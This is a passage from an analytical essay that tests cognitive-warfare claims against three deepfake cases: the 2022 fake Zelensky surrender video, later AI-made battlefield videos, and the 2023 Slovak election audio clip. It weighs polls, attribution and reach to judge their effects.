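# Deepfakes in War and Elections: What Three Cases Show About Cognitive Warfare Claims

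## What does cognitive warfare claim, and what would a deepfake have to do to support it?

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Cognitive warfare is a contested military term for organised efforts to gain advantage by changing how an opponent's soldiers, leaders or public think, decide and behave. Writers on cognitive warfare often name deepfakes as one of its means, and three early incidents have become standard examples of what deepfakes can do. In March 2022, a video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender. A fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing electoral fraud spread two days before the country's September 2023 election. In January 2024, automated phone calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters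 not to vote in the primary.

### Faces and voices

The Zelensky fake was a video and the other two were audio only, which affects how easily an audience can catch them. *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent*, a blog post by the deepfake detection vendor Sensity AI, describes a face swap as the use of software to replace one face in a photo or video with another, so that the target appears to perform someone else's actions. The classic method trains a neural network on many images of two people. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses any face into a short numerical description of its pose, expression and lighting. Two other parts, the decoders, each learn to rebuild one person's face from such a description. The forger films an actor, passes every frame through the encoder and rebuilds it with the target's decoder, which produces the target's face with the actor's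 expression. The forger still has to blend that face into a neck and hairline, keep the light consistent and match the lips to a soundtrack, so a viewer can notice faults in several places.

To clone a voice, a speech model learns from recordings what makes a speaker recognisable (pitch, timbre, accent, rhythm). It then reads out whatever text the forger types, or re-voices words someone else has spoken. Hours of usable recordings of politicians are publicly available. A phone line or a compressed clip on a messaging app hides small defects, and the listener has no face to check the voice against.

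### What NATO's texts say

*Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a literature review in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces the term to 1996 but dates 94% of the scholarly writing to 2021 or later. Much of the recent interest goes back to François du Cluzel (2021), who wrote a study for the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance for future wars. In his account, information warfare tries to control the flow of information, while the goal of cognitive warfare is "not to attack what individuals think but rather the way they think", by wearing down trust in elections, institutions, allies and politicians. He listed deepfakes with fake news and digital avatars as tools that would create new suspicions for anyone to exploit. He thought the stakes were as high as the radical transformation of Western societies. A workshop report from the Innovation Hub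 (2021) extended the claim to how the targets "ultimately" act.

The fullest recent statement of the idea is the NATO Chief Scientist's 2025 report, *Cognitive Warfare*. It repeats the alliance's newest definition of cognitive warfare as the fight for "Cognitive Superiority", which means understanding a situation and making decisions in it better than the adversary does. The report mentions deepfakes twice, once as an example of the disinformation it links to election interference and once as a new form of deception. Both mentions are illustrations and include no evidence of what any particular deepfake achieved. The report and du Cluzel's study each carry a disclaimer that they are not official NATO positions.

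The Chief Scientist's report mentions none of the three incidents, and du Cluzel wrote before all of them. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, Tanna Krewson (2025), who describes herself as the concept's architect, relies instead on Russian messaging after the 2013 chemical attack at Ghouta in Syria, an insurgency in Mozambique and Chinese propaganda in Taiwan. Journalists and advocates made the three fakes prominent. *The Civic Emergency of Cognitive Warfare*, a Substack essay, opens with the Zelensky video. Fortune (2024) put the Slovak clips on a list of deepfakes that threatened elections worldwide, and *Beyond the deepfake hype*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, records speculation that Slovakia's was the first election "swung by deepfakes". GZERO Media's *Deepfakes are on the campaign trail too* called the Biden calls the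 first known use of generative AI to suppress votes in a presidential election. If all three fakes turned out to have had no effect, the popular case for cognitive warfare would lose its best-known examples, but NATO's published case would be unaffected.

### A claim that is hard to lose

The NATO Chief Scientist's report lists the features that set cognitive warfare apart from older psychological and information operations, and the first two bear directly on evidence. Cognitive warfare aims to alter behaviour "without necessarily knowing the outcome of the behavioural change", and it need not have a specific audience or objective.

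This is a reasonable description of an attacker, since a government that wants disorder in a rival country may try many provocations without much caring which of them works. But it is hard to test as a claim, because such different outcomes would all support it. Suppose a forger releases a fake order to surrender. If soldiers lay down their arms, the operation has worked. If nobody surrenders but people become warier of official videos, it has still altered behaviour. If the public rallies to its president, behaviour has again changed, and the clause permits this even though the forger did not foresee it. The Substack essay openly accepts this reasoning when it concludes from the Zelensky video that cognitive warfare "does not need to deceive to succeed" and need only disturb.

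Cognitive warfare can still be measured despite the clause. An observer can choose an outcome to measure even when the attacker did not choose one, as long as the observer does so before seeing the results. Few people have done this in practice. An interview in Polytechnique Insights' *Cognitive warfare* gives some of the reasons: investigators often detect a cognitive effect too late, and the people affected tend to play it down or hide it. INSS's *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, a commentary from the US National Defense University, still lists "cognitive indicators and warnings" first among the things to develop.

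The literature tends to conflate two claims about cognitive warfare. The weak claim, for which there is good evidence, is that adversaries try to change how foreign populations think and act, and use new technology to do it. Krewson cites leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to state security agencies, whose system recommended narratives to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters before the 2024 elections. The strong claim is that such efforts change decisions on a scale that matters, so that armies stop fighting or elections and policies come out differently. Du Cluzel's forecast about Western societies and Krewson's statement that emotions, narratives and identities "can be engineered en masse" are both versions of the strong claim.

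Evidence for the weak claim does little to support the strong one. Krewson concedes that not all the operations in her Taiwan case "proved decisive". Her other two cases had large outcomes, but each had several possible causes. In Mozambique, more than 400,000 people had fled by 2020. Krewson writes that many of them fled because of online rumours, but the same insurgents were also killing local leaders and attacking towns. After Ghouta, the United States backed away from air strikes while Russian outlets spread doubt about the attack. But the British parliament had already voted against taking part, and the false intelligence before the Iraq war had already created distrust.

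### Five questions and an invented election

A deepfake supports the strong claim only if several separate things are true. The following sections check each case against five questions: who did it, how many people it reached, who believed it, who acted on it, and whether the outcome changed.

Attribution matters because warfare implies an adversary, though some definitions are broad; the Defence Horizon review says individual influencers can be actors. Reach is the number of people who saw or heard the fake. It is usually the easiest figure to find and the easiest to misread. Showing belief requires a survey or some other direct evidence. Action means the fake led people to do something they would not otherwise have done. The outcome is the surrender, the vote count or the policy itself.

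Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), two of them with US Air Force affiliations, argue similarly in *Cognitive Warfare* that exposure and engagement figures cannot show whether an attack worked. They want analysts to name the target population, the time window and the decision at stake, and then look for slower decisions, more errors, changed behaviour or lost trust. They separate acute effects, which appear within minutes to days, from chronic effects, which build up over weeks to years. They demonstrate the method with an invented country, "Norland", where commanders have 72 hours to decide on matters such as convoys and curfews, and analysts could use logs of decision times to measure any delay. They also note that the US defence authorisation act for 2026 orders the Department of War to propose a definition of cognitive warfare.

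Rushing and colleagues point out that a fake can do harm without persuading anybody, if officials lose hours dealing with it. For the five questions, such a delay counts as action and needs evidence like any other action.

The number of voters a deepfake reaches is a poor measure of its effect on an election, as an invented example shows. Suppose one million people vote, and a candidate is on course to win by 30,000 votes, or three percentage points. Shortly before polling day, a fake recording of her reaches 300,000 of the voters. Half of them already planned to vote against her, so she has no votes to lose among them. Of the 150,000 supporters who hear it, suppose one in five believes it, and one in ten of those believers changes what they do. That makes 3,000 people. If 2,000 of them stay at home and 1,000 switch to her rival, her lead falls by 4,000 votes to 26,000, because each abstention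 reduces it by one and each switch by two.

| Step | Cautious assumptions | Generous assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Her supporters among them | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Supporters who believe it | 30,000 (1 in 5) | 75,000 (1 in 2) |
| Believers who act on it | 3,000 (1 in 10) | 22,500 (3 in 10) |
| Votes lost from her lead | 4,000 | 30,000 |

Under the cautious assumptions, the fake reaches almost a third of the electorate, changes the conduct of one listener in a hundred, and cuts the candidate's lead from 30,000 votes to 26,000, so she still wins. Under the generous assumptions, the race ends in an exact tie. All these numbers are made up, and the second column is there to warn against concluding too quickly that fakes cannot matter. The shares are multiplied together, so moderate errors in two of them can turn a small loss of votes into a tie. A lead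 of 3,000 votes would have disappeared even under the cautious assumptions. We therefore cannot infer the last row from the first without evidence about the rows between them.

### Is the concept sound?

Some critics doubt that "cognitive warfare" is defined clearly enough to test. In 2024, the political scientists Deppe and Schaal charged NATO's concept with "conceptual stretching", the widening of a term until it covers cases with little in common. Korobeynikov, Davydiuk and Mokhor (2026), in *Ontological Foundations of Cognitive Warfare*, largely accept the charge. In their summary, the term is not clearly separated from hybrid threats and information warfare, and is difficult to turn into something measurable. Nilsson, Haga and Hellström, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, suggest that the concept may repackage long-standing practices, and may serve a political function by drawing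 attention back to neglected forms of conflict.

Samuel Žilinčík (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, an article in the European Journal of International Security, goes further, arguing that war requires violence from both sides, so hostile messaging alone is not war. His more useful objection here is that the literature confuses means with effects, as in the slogan that the brain is both "the target and the weapon", which Krewson also uses. A deepfake is a means of disrupting a society, but the disruption is an effect that may not follow, and even if it does, it may not serve the attacker's political aim. He also finds that the literature offers little on how changes in thought lead to changes in action, a gap he would fill with research on emotions as the source of motivation.

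Žilinčík proposes calling cognitive warfare "attempted subversion" and sorting it by the emotion it targets, such as fear or anger. Calling it "attempted" accepts the weak claim but leaves the strong one open until there is evidence. Sorting by emotion is the weaker part of the proposal, because frightened people may flee, freeze or fight, and a new label doesn't measure anything by itself.

Defenders of the concept concede some of these points. Krewson agrees that the practice is old and calls the word "warfare" "somewhat misleading", because armies cannot deal with the problem alone. She thinks the speed and reach of the technology are new, as is a growing knowledge of how minds work. That is a fair reply to the charge that the concept exaggerates its novelty, but greater reach supports her case only up to the second row of the table. For the rest she relies on a figure that 2–15% of human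 thinking is logical reasoning, though she acknowledges that the statistics are disputed.

*Defining Cognitive Warfare* responds to the criticism that the concept is too broad by embracing its breadth. The review favours a "maximalist" definition, based on the cognitive effect an operation seeks rather than its method, so that the definition will also cover future techniques. But elsewhere it treats intent as secondary, because the impact often comes from the effects themselves. If neither method nor intent defines cognitive warfare, a case can be identified only by its effect, which is what is in dispute about the three fakes.

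The paper by Korobeynikov and colleagues, which the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn published in April 2026, is the most ambitious attempt to fix the concept. They define cognitive warfare as an attack on the stable structures that hold a society together, including shared standards of truth, values, group identity and trust. In their account, damage to one spreads to the others until the society can no longer act coherently. This gives the term a clearer target than NATO's definitions do. But their definition also requires the attack to be invisible, so that the society experiences the induced change as its own development, and it allows effects to take months, years or even generations. They admit that the indicators and metrics for such effects do not yet exist, so researchers cannot yet distinguish an attack that left no trace from one that never happened.

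The three fakes fit this definition badly, since each drew a public denial or an official investigation within days. A slow loss of trust afterwards could still escape notice, and Korobeynikov and colleagues cite research suggesting that even an unsuccessful deepfake may raise general distrust of the media. A researcher can check for this loss of trust, unlike invisibility, by comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not, and asking both groups again some months later.

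## What did the fake Zelensky surrender video achieve?

The Zelensky video was the only one of the three fakes to appear during a war. In it, a fake Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and there is no good evidence that any did. Why it failed is harder to establish than most accounts suggest.

### The hack of 16 March

On 2 March 2022, six days into the full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communication warned that the country's enemies might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky announcing surrender. Two weeks later, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022), hackers broke into the systems of the television channel Ukraine 24, defaced its website and inserted text into its news ticker. The text urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that Zelensky had tried to take Donbas, failed and fled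 Kyiv, according to a summary published the same day by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Television viewers seem to have seen only this text, although a picture caption in DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) describes the deepfake itself as having aired.

The video lasted about a minute and showed an ashen-faced Zelensky at the presidential lectern. His body hardly moved. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* noted that his head was too large and sat badly on his neck. The lip-sync was passable, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'*, but viewers quickly noticed the wrong accent.

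Ukraine 24 announced the hack on Facebook, and within minutes Zelensky posted a video calling the fake a childish provocation and saying Ukraine would not lay down its arms. Facebook and YouTube took the clip down. Twitter removed copies that people posted to deceive and allowed those that exposed the fake. Accounts on VKontakte, the Russian social network, amplified the clip.

The hack almost certainly happened on 16 March, although the main academic study of the episode, *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023), puts it on 14 March. DFRLab dates the hack to 16 March, and the earliest video file it examined had the same date in its metadata. Reuters' *Deepfake footage purports to show Ukrainian president capitulating* (2022) reported the public's ridicule on "Wednesday", which was the 16th. The tweets that Twomey and colleagues collected also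 peaked between 16 and 18 March.

Nobody has claimed responsibility. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers", and DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) attributes it to "pro-Russian actors", but Twomey and colleagues knew of no significant evidence against the Russian government. The best clue is the video file's metadata, which gives a creation time two hours before a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel called "Operational" posted the clip. The channel therefore obtained it very early. Its owners may have been in touch with the hackers, or they may have just downloaded the clip quickly, since saving or converting a video can reset its creation time.

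Neither Wired nor DFRLab gives a view count for the video. The only people DFRLab describes as believing it were in Russia, where some commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted it in desperation and then changed his mind. Ukrainians mocked it. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels admitted that the video was fake but boasted that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. DFRLab reports this claim but cites no surrenders that would support it.

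### Four explanations and one case

The simplest explanation for the video's failure is that it was a bad forgery. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness gave more credit to Ukraine's preparation. Ukraine had warned people about a fake message before it appeared, a tactic known as prebunking, and the warning had made international news. Zelensky could also respond immediately to a worldwide audience, whereas the fake recording in Slovakia spread during a legal ban on election coverage.

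The fourth explanation is that Ukrainians could compare the message with the war around them. Ukraine 24 made this argument in its denial, saying that nobody was going to give up, especially while the Russian army was taking losses. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology at the research organisation CNA, told Wired that a more professional video "could have created a lot of confusion" if it had come out early in a more successful advance on Kyiv.

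All four conditions held on the same day, so the case cannot show which of them mattered. If the poor quality was enough to make the video fail, the warning and the denial were unnecessary, and a good forgery might have worked. If the state of the war was enough, a perfect forgery would have failed too. Both explanations fit everything that happened on 16 March, but they give a government very different reasons to worry about the next fake.

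Gregory compared Ukraine with Myanmar, where a 2021 video appeared to show a detained former minister saying he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice were distorted, and many people suspected a fake. The minister could not speak freely, and technical analysis never established whether the video was real. The comparison suggests that a credible denial helps, but the cases also differ because the Myanmar video was about a secret payment, which the public could not check.

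An experimenter could separate three of the explanations by showing each of eight groups a good or bad version of a fake, with or without a warning beforehand and with or without a denial afterwards. The fourth explanation can't be tested this way, because nobody can randomly assign people to a war that is going well or badly.

### Real footage, called fake

The study by Twomey and colleagues is the closest thing to a record of how people reacted, though it covers a different public from the one the hackers addressed. The researchers searched Twitter for posts from 1 January to 1 August 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". Excluding retweets, they found 4,869 tweets. They removed 1,984 that only passed on news stories, 691 in languages outside the study, 590 duplicates, 212 that consisted of links to images or videos, and 161 with too little text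 to analyse. Most of the remaining 1,231 were in English, and the rest were in German or French. The researchers then did a thematic analysis, labelling the ideas in the tweets and grouping the labels into broader themes.

Much of the misinformation in the tweets studied came from people who called real media fake. People did this in 60 tweets and correctly identified a deepfake in 11. One popular target was a genuine clip in which a video artefact made Vladimir Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was in hiding or seriously ill. In 85 tweets, people said that deepfakes had undermined their trust in footage from the war, and 21 tweets described the whole war as a deepfake.

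Comparing the 60 false accusations with only 11 sensible checks makes the public look more confused than it was. Another 25 tweets pointed out signs that a video was not a deepfake, which brings the sensible checks to 36. The false accusations were about 5% of the tweets analysed. Twomey and colleagues offer the counts as a rough guide to their themes, not as a measure of how common each view was.

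The search terms are a more serious limitation. Someone who believed the surrender video had no reason to call it a deepfake, so the search would have missed them. Twomey and colleagues acknowledge this. The near absence of believers from the data is therefore weak evidence of how many there were. The team also excluded posts in Ukrainian and Russian, partly because its members were not fluent in those languages and partly to avoid distressing combat footage. Twitter was also comparatively unpopular in Eastern Europe. For these reasons, the results cannot show how the video affected the soldiers and civilians it addressed. They also cannot show that the video caused the distrust the study found, since some of these users may have believed in conspiracies long before March 2022.

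Twomey and colleagues relate the false accusations to what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. People gain this benefit when public awareness of fakes lets them dismiss genuine recordings as fake. If a real recording catches a minister taking a bribe, a denial sounds absurd to a public that has never heard of voice cloning. Once everyone knows that software can copy a voice, the minister can claim that software made the recording, and the accusers have to prove that it is authentic. The excuse becomes more plausible as awareness spreads, even if nobody makes more fakes.

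The tweets are evidence of the suspicion that such a liar would rely on. They are weaker evidence of the liar's dividend itself, because most of these users doubted real footage of their own accord, and the study does not identify an official who escaped blame as a result. Twomey and colleagues write only of an environment that might lead to the liar's dividend.

### The price of a warning

If awareness of deepfakes increases the liar's dividend, prebunking has a downside. Twomey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training made people better at spotting deepfakes but reduced their ability to recognise real media by 9%. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) reported a worse result from two survey experiments. Their warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos, and made them more likely to think a video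 was fake even when it was real.

The harm from warning people about deepfakes depends on how rare deepfakes are. Suppose somebody watches 1,000 clips from a war, and ten are deepfakes. A warning that exposes all ten would be a great success by the usual standard. But if it also makes the viewer reject 9% of the 990 genuine clips, they will disbelieve about 89 true reports. These numbers are invented, but as long as real footage greatly outnumbers fakes, a small rise in general suspicion can do more harm than the fakes would have done.

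This is a stronger argument against telling people to distrust video in general than against Ukraine's warning of 2 March, which named a speaker and a message. Viewers could act on that warning by doubting one particular announcement. In the tweets, 36 people responded to the fake as something they had expected. Such a narrow warning seems likely to reduce trust less than a general one, but the study did not compare the two.

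Ukraine also made synthetic media, including a computer-generated film of Paris under bombardment and a deepfake of Putin admitting to war crimes in Mariupol. Some users replied to the computer-generated films that a government able to make such footage could have faked its other evidence too. There were only about 15 such tweets, but Twomey and colleagues recommend that institutions that depend on public trust keep deepfakes out of their messaging. Ukraine's gains don't seem to outweigh the risk.

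### Did better fakes do better?

Forgers now have far better tools than they did in 2022, which allows a rough test of the first explanation. If the video failed only because it was poorly made, later fakes should have fooled many people.

In DFRLab's judgement, forgers had not done so by April 2024. Three videos from November 2023, in which Ukraine's commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi appeared to accuse Zelensky of murdering his aide, were better than the surrender video but still had awkward gestures and expressions. Forgers had more success with small audiences. Members of Ukraine's International Legion joined a video call with a fake Petro Poroshenko, the former president, and agreed with inflammatory remarks about Zelensky. The callers blamed a bad connection for the flaws in the picture. In June 2022, calls from a fake mayor of Kyiv had also fooled the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and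 Vienna for a time. Twomey and colleagues think those callers probably reused or re-voiced an old interview. In a live call the target has to respond at once, and a convincing pretext can matter as much as the image.

The next wave came in November 2025, during the battle for the town of Pokrovsk. Dozens of AI-generated clips showed men in Ukrainian uniform weeping, surrendering or leaving the front. One TikTok account gained over 300,000 likes and several million views before TikTok deleted it, according to an investigation by the news agency AFP cited in Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of “surrendering” Ukrainian soldiers*. Some clips still had obvious faults, such as a floating stretcher, and some carried the logo of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. But an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, said in NBC News' *As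 war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray Ukrainian soldiers in peril* that many of the Sora videos had no visible inconsistencies.

The captions suggest that the clips were aimed at viewers outside Ukraine, although one specialist told AFP that they worked by wearing down Ukrainian morale. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation said that most of the captions were in foreign languages, according to UNN's *A wave of fake AI videos about Ukrainian soldiers 'surrendering' is spreading*, and AFP found versions in Greek, Romanian, Bulgarian, Czech, Polish and French. People in those countries knew less about the front than Ukrainians did, and no president was going to publicly deny a video of an anonymous soldier crying. Alexei Gubanov, an exiled Russian YouTuber whose face the forgers had used, said that "a lot of people believe this". He could see the comments,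 but nobody seems to have surveyed the viewers, and a researcher told AFP that the effect of individual videos was difficult to measure.

In August 2026, forgers again impersonated named politicians. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) summarises NewsGuard's finding that fake videos of two members of parliament had about 130,000 views in two weeks on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. The article says such a fake "does not need to fool every viewer to be effective", but gives no evidence that the videos influenced anyone. Many followers of those channels presumably already wanted Ukraine to surrender.

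These later cases suggest that poor quality was not the only reason the 2022 video failed. Fakes have become much harder to detect, and some have reached millions of people, but no deepfake is known to have persuaded Ukrainian troops to surrender.

### Russian commanders and their phantom victories

The best evidence that battlefield fakes have affected military decisions comes from the Russian army. In September 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that publishes daily assessments of the front, reported on a new kind of fake. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) described how Russian sources used AI-made or AI-altered videos to claim control of places that Russia had not taken. ISW counted 35 suspect videos from June to August. *российские генералы начали показывать Путину фейковые победы в Украине*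 (2026), UNN's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that ISW was highly confident about only ten.

The usual method is to insert soldiers with a Russian flag into genuine footage of a real place, as Federalna's *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje uspjeha na frontu* (2026) explains. Analysts can still geolocate the video correctly by matching its buildings and terrain to a map, but the match no longer proves that any soldiers were there.

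ISW thinks the videos were probably meant to weaken Western support for Ukraine by suggesting that its front was collapsing. One of its analysts described them as part of an "information operation or cognitive warfare campaign". But he also judged that individual units made them on their own initiative, without central coordination, according to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). ISW says some units may have been hiding failures from their superiors. It is not clear that a unit faking a victory to satisfy its own general is waging a campaign against anyone, even if the defence ministry later reposts the clip.

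The reported capture of the town of Dobropillia shows how such a lie can reach the top of the command. In October 2026 field commanders told Putin they had taken the town, and he announced it publicly. The defence ministry circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building, in which the flag suddenly jumps to the building's opposite edge. Nearly three weeks after the announcement, Ukrainian forces still held their lines in the town. According to one of the Financial Times' sources, a claim passes from colonel to general and up to the commander-in-chief while the troops are already retreating, and headquarters then orders them to hold the place and attack the next one. *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (Rydman, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a Russian war blogger, who says distorted reports give the command a false picture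 of the front.

The military analyst Rob Lee said on 5 December that the Russian command had removed a regimental commander in the Dobropillia area. NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026) reports that the commander had presented AI-altered videos as proof of advances. ISW could not say whether the removal was an isolated case or the start of a wider effort against false reporting.

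If these accounts are right, Russian commanders gave orders based on advances that never happened. It is unclear how much the videos contributed to this. Russian officers were sending up false reports, which bloggers call "pretty reports", long before they had video generators. The exaggeration also goes well beyond the 35 clips. Putin claimed in September that Russia had taken 6,500 square kilometres since the start of the year, while the independent estimates that the Financial Times cited put the figure at 1,500 at most. A forged flag may make a false report more convincing, but the general who receives it often has his own reasons to accept it. Even if the videos were decisive, they misled the army that made them, whereas NATO's idea of cognitive warfare is about gaining an advantage over an adversary.

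### NATO's planners and one fake news report

A NATO exercise in late 2025 tested more directly whether a deepfake can change a military decision. The detailed account comes from *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, who heads public-sector business at Reality Defender. The company sells deepfake detection and made the fakes for the exercise. Experienced planners received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but they also saw a fabricated news video that suggested there was one. Under time pressure, they ordered military action in the exercise's fictional region based on the video.

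This is the clearest reported example of professionals believing a deepfake and acting on it. The exercise was part of the Innovation Continuum, which NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Scaling Innovation Across the Alliance* (2026) describes as a repeating cycle of trying out new technology with military users. But Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many trusted the video, or whether anyone had told them that some of the media might be false. She concludes that the exercise "proved" even the most skilled officers vulnerable and that the answer is automated detection, which her company sells.

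The setting may also have encouraged the mistake. People in a war game know that the organisers wrote every item they receive, so they may reasonably assume that a dramatic news report is meant to start the action. Rauschenbach mentions no comparison group. A second team of planners, given the same false news as a written bulletin, would have shown whether the mistake depended on the deepfake or whether any alarming report would have caused it.

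## Did a fake recording decide Slovakia's 2023 election?

Slovakia held an early parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, and two parties led the field. Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, promised to stop military aid to Ukraine. Progressive Slovakia (PS), led by Michal Šimečka, was liberal and pro-European. On 28 September a fake recording of Šimečka plotting electoral fraud began to spread, and two days later Smer won by five percentage points. PS may have lost some votes because of the recording, but it almost certainly did not decide the election.

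### A conversation that never happened

The clip lasts two minutes and thirteen seconds and shows a subtitled still picture of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that their voices discuss plans to buy the votes of Roma people, manipulate the count and bribe journalists. Tódová's voice has odd intonation and leaves sentences unfinished. Tódová thought the clip was too silly for anyone to believe, until friends told her that university-educated colleagues were sharing it. Earlier in the campaign, the far-right party Republika had posted a milder fake in which Šimečka seemed to announce that he would raise the price of beer, according to Levine and Savoia's *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger*.

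Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, traced how the fraud clip spread for the Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak newsroom. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, forwarded the clip to his public Telegram channel at 12:05 on 28 September, and over 13,000 users saw it there. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two personal Facebook accounts at about three o'clock, drawing about 50,000 views and 3,236 reshares. People also sent the clip and a transcript by chain email.

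By then the election silence period had begun. Slovak law bans campaigning for the last 48 hours before a vote, and the media and politicians are supposed to keep quiet about the election. Officials could say only that the clip concerned the chairman of one of the parties, and the police posted a general warning about AI-generated recordings. Šimečka and Denník N still denied immediately that the clip was authentic, and AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, published its debunking shortly before ten that evening. The ban mainly kept Slovak newspapers and broadcasters from spreading the denial.

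Schneier's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023) explains that Meta's policy on manipulated media then covered faked video but not faked audio. The clip was a video file, but only its sound was fake. Meta could still act on AFP's verdict, and Facebook flagged the clip as false the same day, but Marček's post was still online in November.

### Who made it?

As of 2026, nobody appears to have publicly identified the clip's makers. Harabin had forwarded it from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced any further. He had shared that account's posts 27 times before, including photographs apparently taken by someone accompanying him at a festival that month. This suggests that the account's owner knew him, but the owner may have received the clip from somebody else. Harabin told Kőváry Sólymos that he did not remember sharing it.

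Daniel Milo, who then ran the Slovak interior ministry's centre against hybrid threats, worked from the hypothesis that Russia was responsible. The timing is suggestive, because Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of arranging a victory for PS through blackmail and bribery on the day the clip appeared. Kőváry Sólymos dates the first Russian news report of the accusation to 11:43, before Harabin's post, but The Dial places the statement two hours after the post. Milo conceded that his centre could not prove a connection.

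The shared theme of rigging is weak evidence too, because a Slovak forger could easily have chosen it without help from Moscow. Smer and Republika had both campaigned on possible election manipulation, and a survey found that up to 54% of voters feared fraud.

Tódová filed a criminal complaint, and a Slovak prosecutor had decided to investigate by March 2024, according to Women Press Freedom's *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023). Slovakia's interior minister spoke in July 2025 about a separate inquiry into foreign influence on the 2023 election. TASR's *Sutaj Estok* (2025) reports that he was referring to an alleged British campaign to encourage young people to vote.

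### What the polls can and cannot say

The claim that the clip decided the election began as a question. *Beyond the deepfake hype* records that a Times headline on 7 October 2023 asked whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes. Others stated it as fact. The Dial's subtitle says that an altered video "swung a recent national election", although the article says there is no way to gauge the effect definitively.

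Part of the suspicion arose because two exit polls had pointed to a PS victory, as DW's *Slovakia elections* (2023) reported, but Smer won. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so any voters the clip had moved from PS to Smer would have told them they chose Smer. A gap between an exit poll and the count therefore points to a problem with the poll, such as supporters of one party refusing to answer.

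Polls taken before 28 September are a better baseline. Six firms finished their interviews between 24 and 26 September. One of them, Focus, questioned 1,017 people in person, according to its *Volebné preferencie politických strán* (2023).

| Poll or result | Smer (%) | PS (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMS, to 24 September | 19.4 | 19.7 | PS by 0.3 |
| Ipsos, to 25 September | 20.6 | 19.8 | Smer by 0.8 |
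| SANEP, to 25 September | 22.6 | 16.1 | Smer by 6.5 |
| AKO, to 26 September | 17.7 | 18.0 | PS by 0.3 |
| Focus, to 26 September | 18.0 | 16.6 | Smer by 1.4 |
| Median, to 26 September | 19.8 | 19.3 | Smer by 0.5 |
| Average of the six | 19.7 | 18.3 | Smer by 1.4 |
| Election result | 22.9 | 18.0 | Smer by 5.0 |
| Focus exit poll | 21.9 | 23.5 | PS by 1.6 |
| Median exit poll | 19.1 | 20.0 | PS by 0.9 |

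Smer led in four of the six polls taken before anybody heard the clip. Its final lead was 3.6 points larger than the polling average, almost entirely because Smer itself won more votes than the polls had suggested. PS, the party the clip attacked, finished only 0.3 points below its polling average. That difference is well within the error of such polls, so it is not a sign that PS supporters deserted the party.

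Smer's extra three points could still be a late swing. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurare*, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that every agency underestimated Smer because some of its anti-system voters apparently refuse to talk to pollsters. The exit polls fit this explanation, since they understated Smer even among people who had already voted and could no longer change their minds. Some Republika supporters may still have moved to Smer at the end, as Republika fell from an average of 7.4% in the six polls to 4.8% in the election. The clip could have encouraged them, but they would have been moving between two parties hostile to PS.

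### Could 130,000 views move 147,881 votes?

*Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky* (Štátna komisia pre voľby a kontrolu financovania politických strán, 2023), the state election commission's official record, lists 681,017 votes for Smer and 533,136 for PS, out of 2,967,896 valid votes. The margin was 147,881 votes, or 4.98 percentage points. Each switch from PS to Smer changes the margin by two votes, so the clip would have had to cause at least 73,941 switches to put Smer in front. If it made PS supporters stay at home instead, it would have had to keep at least 147,882 of them from voting.

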